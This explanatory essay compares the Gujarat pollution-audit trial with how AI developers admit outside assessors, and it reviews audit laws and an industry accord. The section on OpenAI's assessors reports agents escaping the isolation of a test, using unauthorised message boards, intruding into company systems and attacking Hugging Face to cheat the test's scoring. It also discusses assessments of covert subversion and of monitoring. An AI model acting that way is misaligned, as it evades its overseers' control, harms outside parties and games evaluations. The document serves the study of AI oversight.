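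Manufacturers asked the court to end the scheme because the board ignored the reports, which it thought too unreliable to use. The court refused in 2010 and told the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives of the office", as Pande (2016) recounts in a teaching case.

### How the trial worked

The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a new auditing system and 240 stayed under the old one.

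Under the new system, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and the factory had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

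The pool consisted of money raised for the study, so the trial did not test a pool financed by the factories themselves.

The economists also used the repeat measurements, or backchecks, to estimate the true values. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. They had no future business to protect, because the rules did not let them audit factories of this class. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced checks at a sample of factories under the old system. The economists did not pass those results to the board or use them to set anyone's pay.

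Backchecks are an imperfect measure of the truth. Factories knew when the auditor would come but not when the college would, so a factory could run its filters for the auditor and turn them off afterwards. An honest auditor would then report less pollution than the college found. This could explain some of the difference between the two sets of readings, but not the pattern the economists found.

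### Readings just below the limit

The pattern was clearest for particulates, the dust and soot in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73 per cent of factories at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, and only 7 per cent above it. In the backchecks, 19 per cent of factories were in that range and 59 per cent were above the limit. Cleaning up for an auditor's visit would have lowered factories' readings, but it probably wouldn't have put so many just under the limit.

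The backchecks also found more factories with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just inside the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Auditors therefore seem to have invented readings for some clean factories too.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end false reporting. Its auditors still put 39 per cent of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the backchecks found 14 per cent.

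Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory assigned to it than at one that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' reports depend on the terms of their work. It is weaker evidence of the unconscious bias that moral seduction theory describes, because an auditor who reports a measurement that nobody took knows it is false.

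### What happened to the pollution

From April to July 2011, several months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at factories under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre the economists are affiliated with, puts the reduction at 28 per cent.

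Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The board's enforcement probably explains this pattern, since a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for readings more than ten times the limit.

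The estimated reduction also depends on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because these factories had records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive".

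### Which part of the reform worked?

The factories under the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and backchecks together because the sample was too small to test them separately, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the parts would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked. Backchecks would have less effect if factories could still rehire lenient auditors, and a randomly assigned auditor would still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

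The auditors in the Gujarat trial also knew that someone might repeat their work, so the trial does not prove that an auditor becomes reliable just because the company no longer chooses and pays them.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the fixed fee and backchecks, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped when the bonus began, by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend and to the factories under the old system. Auditors seem to have become more truthful once they were paid for accuracy, even though they already had a fixed fee and faced backchecks.

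But the economists did not randomise the bonus, and other things changed at about the same time. The number of audit firms working under the new system rose from 18 to 27. The economists also showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been, to demonstrate the bonus formula. Seeing this may have made auditors more careful for fear of being caught, even without a bonus.

### More inspections had less effect

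The same economists ran a second trial alongside the first, this time of the board's own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate for some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more. The inspectors were finding violations, since an earlier version of the paper reports that these factories were more than twice as likely to receive a citation.

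The extra visits were poorly targeted. When the board chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most as often as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though the board had poor information about pollution.

Assigning auditors at random worked better because factories could no longer choose their own. Choosing which factories to inspect at random was less effective, since the regulator had some knowledge of where to look. A regulator of AI could apply both findings by choosing the assessor at random and letting the assessor decide which risks to examine most closely.

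### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's permission, and the new rules took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials choose who audits a factory, and the factories pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL. The economists' grant report, reproduced on Grantome, says the state also began paying auditors centrally. In April 2020, the board was still allotting auditors "through randomization" (*Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment Of Environment*, Simpliance).

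Gujarat kept the parts of the reform that make auditors more independent, but the backchecks, which would reveal whether auditors were telling the truth, did not last. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors would have their work "double-checked for accuracy". 3ie found that by 2019 officials were reading the audit reports themselves but had not hired anyone to repeat the measurements.

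India's national auditor later examined the scheme's audit reports from 26 industrial units, including power stations and refineries, for its 2022 report (chapter *Other important issues*). Some of the air pollution data did not match the board's inspections or the factories' continuous monitors. The audit reports were also not public, and most did not calculate the total pollution emitted. The national auditor concluded that these gaps defeated the scheme's purpose. It reviewed files and did not compare the new system with the old, so it did not show that the reform had failed. Backchecks could help explain why the readings did not match.

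Other states have been slow to follow. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on similar schemes but continued to let factories certify themselves. Mongabay India's *External auditors to ‘supplement’ monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 allow a company to hire its own auditor or the government to assign one. The rules forbid financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, but leave fees to later guidelines.

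### How much applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries, and AI differs from pollution in important ways. A backcheck needs something a second person can measure. Some AI tests meet this requirement, such as those that measure how often a model completes a particular cyberattack on a simulated network. These tests may be easier to repeat than pollution readings, because a developer can store the exact version of a model, while a factory's waste changes from day to day.

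Nobody can backcheck an estimate of how much a delay would reduce the chance of disaster. A regulator could pay assessors for agreeing with a second assessor, but that would reward them for guessing what the other would write. Paying assessors for accuracy could therefore work for repeatable tests but not for the final judgement about risk.

Many AI risks also have no legal limit. Without a limit, an assessor cannot place results just below it, and an investigator cannot count false reports of compliance. A developer's own thresholds could serve as limits if they were precise enough, but the developer could change them.

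The shortage of qualified assessors is a more practical problem. More than 40 audit firms worked in the trial's first year, and the colleges that checked their work did not compete with them for factories. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, so the assessor and the organisation checking its work might be rivals, or might go easy on each other because they expect to swap roles. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for auditors who need time to learn a client's business. This would suit AI, though it would also give the assessor more time to grow close to the developer.

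The 80 per cent reduction in false reports is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. The finding that the same firm reports differently when the client hires it is more likely to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. The failure of the old safeguards is also more likely to apply. Qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not produce honest reports when factories chose the auditor, paid too little for the work and rarely faced a check. A pool to pay AI evaluators would need to cover the real cost of testing and of having someone else repeat part of it.

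Even accurate reports changed behaviour mainly at factories that faced serious penalties, so an honest assessor of AI would probably need a regulator willing to impose such penalties.

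## OpenAI's outside assessors

Auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once factories could no longer choose and pay them. OpenAI still chooses the outsiders who assess its models and sets most of the terms of their work. In August 2026, three researchers published their findings from six days inside the company investigating an attack by its AI agents. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for further assessments.

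### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had intended to isolate them. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring software worked so they could cheat.

OpenAI let the safety nonprofit METR send in a team of three. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's own account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its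 usual policy, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

The original plan allowed two days on site. The team pointed out gaps in the records it had received, and OpenAI invited it back twice to fill them. The team started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. To check whether any were missing, it took 100 random messages between the agents and tried to trace each one to its sender. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on their message board. Outside judges can rarely test so directly whether a company has handed over what they need.

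OpenAI was stricter about which questions the team could investigate. The team could examine what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. But OpenAI had deactivated the main model and told the team that its own researchers could not use it either.

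The inquiry's agreed period began on 26 June, although The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the inquiry to the single week of the attack. Nearly all the transcripts, however, dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after the period ended. The public can therefore learn a lot from the inquiry about the agents but much less about the company, including why its staff let the tests continue after the warning signs of late June and early July.

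Many of the transcripts were too long for three people to read in the time available, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told The Indian Express that its main fault was being "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. One investigator half-seriously called the effort a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

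The team did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. It also thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. If so, the short schedule made the findings less reliable as well as less complete.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed only thirty quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report to the company had over 100. The team said that, apart from redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust, but it tells them more than a report that did not mention redactions.

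### Promises of deeper access

Companies had long controlled what evaluators could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company approved which of its non-public details could appear.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first step towards controlling the pace of AI development, and pledged that Anthropic would admit them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions.

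In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It also wanted to survey a developer's models broadly for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. It wrote that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

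Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since details of how a company trains a model are valuable to its rivals. But those details can also show whether the training made the model dangerous.

### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz quotes the announcements at length, and the table summarises the terms.

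| Assessor | Task | Access | Staff interviews | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Released and unreleased models, relevant training data, monitoring systems | Approved staff; OpenAI must know about substantive talks with others | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
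| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining models' inner workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for the public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, with training, test and monitoring records | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Approved researchers | No publication of results about internal-only models |

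It is also unclear whether OpenAI is paying any of the four. METR's usual policy is not to accept payment. OpenAI will give Apollo and Transluce tools and computing power.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a second of about eight weeks in early 2027. The second would include information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models, which none of the first four assessments covers.

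METR will examine only the largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. This is much narrower than the broad survey METR proposed, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive". Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests have missed. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but a problem could also arise elsewhere. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, as a research model that it had not intended for production. METR will also assess the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models if the two can agree on the scope.

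Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. One clear case of attempted subversion would disprove the third claim, but even a large number of clean records could not prove it. The value of a finding of "no evidence" will therefore depend on how freely Apollo can search.

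### Apollo's rule on attestation

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week to speed up a training run. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it found. If it had no access to those logs, it would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

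There is a reasonable case for this rule because engineers can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an attestation, unlike a private conversation, puts the company on record. In court, S&P had trouble disowning specific statements it had made about its own conduct.

But readers would learn very little from a refusal. OpenAI might refuse because the engineer was wrong, or because the answer would expose a trade secret or be embarrassing. If the agreement allows, Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many it received and the general subject of each. The rule may also discourage people from talking, since OpenAI could sometimes guess who had prompted a request for an attestation.

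Similar limits apply to redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion if the evidence is confidential, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. These limits should protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, so the public may have to accept some findings without being able to check them.

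### Objections, and OpenAI's reasons

Several critics think the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. She said employees help outsiders notice what they are missing. Nathan Calvin called METR's task "extremely narrow", though he considered the agreements a reasonable first step. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

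Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and can choose which staff the team speaks to. It also notes that OpenAI has given the four assessors very different amounts of time and access. Mowshowitz thinks the most important omission is that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

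That omission matters more than the lack of access to Slack messages. An assessor can learn a lot about a model without learning whether managers ignored a warning about it. The decisions OpenAI made before the Hugging Face attack would probably fall outside all four assessments, as they fell outside the August inquiry.

OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says its procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and it told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also expects the assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated" and that the work supports the company's commitments under a White House accord signed in September.

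A company that has just suffered a serious security failure has some reason to admit outsiders gradually, and splitting the work among four organisations brings in more kinds of expertise than one would. But Altman did not describe a gradual process when he made his promise, and by November a rival had already given one evaluator much more access.

### What Anthropic has put in place

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

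METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. In principle, METR could report that Anthropic had broken its own safety policy, whereas none of OpenAI's four assessors has the task of investigating whether OpenAI has followed its policy.

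The new terms replaced much weaker ones. On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had carried out under an earlier arrangement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication review. That is reassuring about this review, but reviewers who know that a company can block their work may write more cautiously from the start.

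METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

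Anthropic listed four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Accenture does not seem to meet the condition on independence, and SecureBio does not yet meet the one on publishing. METR comes much closer to meeting all four, though the restriction on architecture information could matter if a risk came from the model's design.

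Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The access may be similar, but bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas Anthropic can ignore a warning that METR publishes. Publication still has some effect. NPR reports that a recent outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development raised concern in the field, and that some people are calling for new regulation of such work.

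### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company.

AAL-1 reflects the best existing practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. AAL-3 takes these changes further and covers the full range of relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

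The August inquiry belongs at AAL-1. It had unusually rich evidence about one incident and tested whether that evidence was complete, but OpenAI supplied all the data and excluded its own conduct from the questions.

Apollo's assessment falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its access to training data and unreleased models is typical of AAL-2, but Apollo will focus much more on the models and their safeguards than on the company, and it will sometimes depend on OpenAI's attestations. METR's and Transluce's work at OpenAI is closer to AAL-1, because each covers one part of the development process. Goodfire's work is hard to grade because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like technical help than an audit.

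METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the best candidate for AAL-2. METR can get information directly instead of relying on what the company prepares for it, and it can report on practices as well as models. But these grades are based on the terms of access, and METR will have to use that access thoroughly to produce an AAL-2 audit. The arrangement could not reach AAL-4, because six people with employees' access could still miss something that managers had hidden from most employees.

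Greater assurance costs more. The August inquiry used $400,000 of credits in six days, not counting anyone's time, and an audit of a whole company would need far more people for far longer. It would also need repeating, since a reassuring report on OpenAI's largest training run would provide little information about the next one. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and they want auditors to withdraw conclusions once their assumptions no longer hold.

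Staff from Transluce, METR and Apollo helped write the paper, but the standard is demanding for all three organizations, since most of their work for OpenAI falls short of AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board. OpenAI could easily adopt this recommendation. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so it would be an obvious recipient of the full report. None of the published terms requires OpenAI to act on the assessors' findings.

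### What the assessors stand to gain or lose

METR depends on access, though not on fees. Wijk and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said this concern had affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

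METR's unusually frank admission about its own incentives shows that an evaluator can refuse payment and still have a reason to please the company. A bond rater loses a fee when it loses a client, whereas METR could lose the ability to investigate at all. Some experts told Reuters that letting companies choose their evaluators threatens the evaluators' independence. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

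The free credits are a smaller concern. METR discloses on its *Featured Research* page that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it model access and tokens, which are credits for using the models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect more than one project. But an evaluator has to run the models somehow, and because the credits come from five competing companies, no single company has much control.

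People also move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and METR already struggles to hire enough researchers. Cooling-off periods would reduce the problem but would also leave fewer people able to do the work.

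Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, dated 9 July 2026, two days before copies of that model joined the attack on Hugging Face. If Apollo now finds that such tests miss important behaviour, it may be criticising its own earlier work. Apollo also promotes a monitoring product called Watcher, so it could gain if developers decided they needed better monitoring.

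OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a sign of good motives, which is plausible given the sum. But OpenAI might approach Goodfire again, which gives Goodfire a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

Critics also say that evaluators such as METR are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. These critics suspect that people with this background exaggerate the danger. Any such bias would work against an evaluator's incentive to soften its findings because it needs access, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

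Publishing the evidence would help with both, because readers who distrust an evaluator's outlook could judge the material for themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for this on other grounds. Writing in a personal capacity a month after the inquiry, she warned that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to test. Apollo's four claims are an attempt to provide that precision. But until researchers settle how to measure the risk, two competent assessors could read the same transcripts and reach different conclusions, and the public would need to see the transcripts to understand why.

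## Audit laws in Illinois and California, and the White House Accord

OpenAI and Anthropic each choose which outsiders to admit and on what terms. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has passed two laws about auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six technology companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

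| | Illinois | California | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | They have promised to, but no law makes them |
| Who qualifies as an auditor? | Anyone with demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier safety | Any auditor may register; the state will also designate some as expert organisations | Undefined |
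| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | Unstated, so in practice the developer |
| What counts as a conflict? | A financial interest in each other, or a fee that depends on the result | An interest likely to impair independence, or auditing one's own work | Undefined |
| Who reads the report? | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |
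| What follows from a bad finding? | A possible penalty of up to $1m, or $3m for a repeat | Nothing automatic | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act's audit rule applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500m.

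The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, and assesses the company's internal controls. This is a narrower task than deciding whether a model is safe. Each developer must publish its framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. It lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as risk thresholds and the use of models inside the company, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

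In the worked example, this auditor could find that the risk team had skipped a test the framework required. It would not have to ask whether the team should have estimated 0.1 points instead of 0.03. The audit would still fill a gap in OpenAI's November agreements, which do not task any of the four assessors with checking whether the company follows its own policy. If the law had applied in 2026, an auditor might have had to report that OpenAI classified Astra as critical before updating its rules for critical models.

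The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which cannot depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants to keep the work still has a reason to be lenient. The law also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit it. The law does not limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer, or stop an auditor from auditing controls it helped design.

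Auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need, but for security reasons the developer can require them to read it on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor with few notes would find it harder to defend a disputed finding.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, but only for reasons such as trade secrets or security, and must generally describe and justify them. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. If they obtain a full copy, the law protects it from public-records requests, but it gives them no express right to one. An attorney general who suspected that a redaction hid a violation might have to go to court to find out.

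A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. The firm in the worked example gains $1.1bn by releasing at once, and a $3m penalty is less than 0.3 per cent of that. The firm could also avoid the penalty by making vaguer promises in its framework. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

The published report may matter more than the penalty. Only the attorney general can sue under this law, but it leaves people's existing legal rights intact. Someone harmed by a model could bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite a signed report showing that the developer had ignored its own safety rules. That would give the court some of the evidence it needs to judge whether the developer took enough care.

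### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two California laws in September 2026. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and are free from the developer's control. It must also write procedures for suspending a body that loses its independence or misrepresents its work.

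These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, and no company has to hire one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes to its funding, but not on what it found at any developer.

A developer might still want an assessment to help defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This also gives developers a reason to look for a lenient auditor. Judges can limit the problem by giving weight to what the auditor examined and found, and very little to the fact that an audit took place.

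According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 provided for a new state commission and for audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance. The final law includes neither the commission nor the audits against the advanced standard. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. Fathom staff also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

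The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls companies need to comply with state law. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor must supply its business details, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and its operating procedure. It must use competent staff, but the law does not require the agency to test them first. The register will carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it.

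AB 1405 has clearer conflict-of-interest rules than the Illinois law. Auditors cannot assess a system or control that they materially designed or operated for the client. They also cannot assign anyone who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. Staff cannot seek a job with the client during an audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. An earlier version would have made them wait a year. The change matters because people often move between evaluators and developers, and an auditor hoping for a job has a reason to be agreeable even before receiving an offer.

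Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's own standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it passes the complaint to the California Board of Accountancy. This arrangement may be sensible, since accountants already have detailed rules about conflicts of interest, but an accountant who follows those rules may still be unable to judge a risk estimate for a frontier model.

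The auditor gives its report to the client and has no duty to publish it. An auditor can lose its registration for other violations, after notice and a chance to correct the problem. The agency may investigate when someone complains, but outsiders who have never seen a report are unlikely to know of anything to complain about. The law protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, and they are better placed than outsiders to notice it.

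Omidyar Network (2026), which makes grants and investments in technology, supported the two bills as complementary measures. They would also complement the Illinois law, which requires an audit but includes no system for recognising good auditors. California is building such a system, without requiring frontier developers to use it. A developer could meet its Illinois duty by hiring a body that California had designated, and Illinois could accept the designation as evidence of competence.

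### What the White House Accord promises

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

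The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the same controls. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text.

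The accord covers training as well as deployment, and the first layer includes stopping models from hacking other systems. The attack on Hugging Face would have fallen within its scope. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method and will meet to develop standards themselves. OpenAI's narrow reviews and METR's much broader access at Anthropic could both satisfy the promise.

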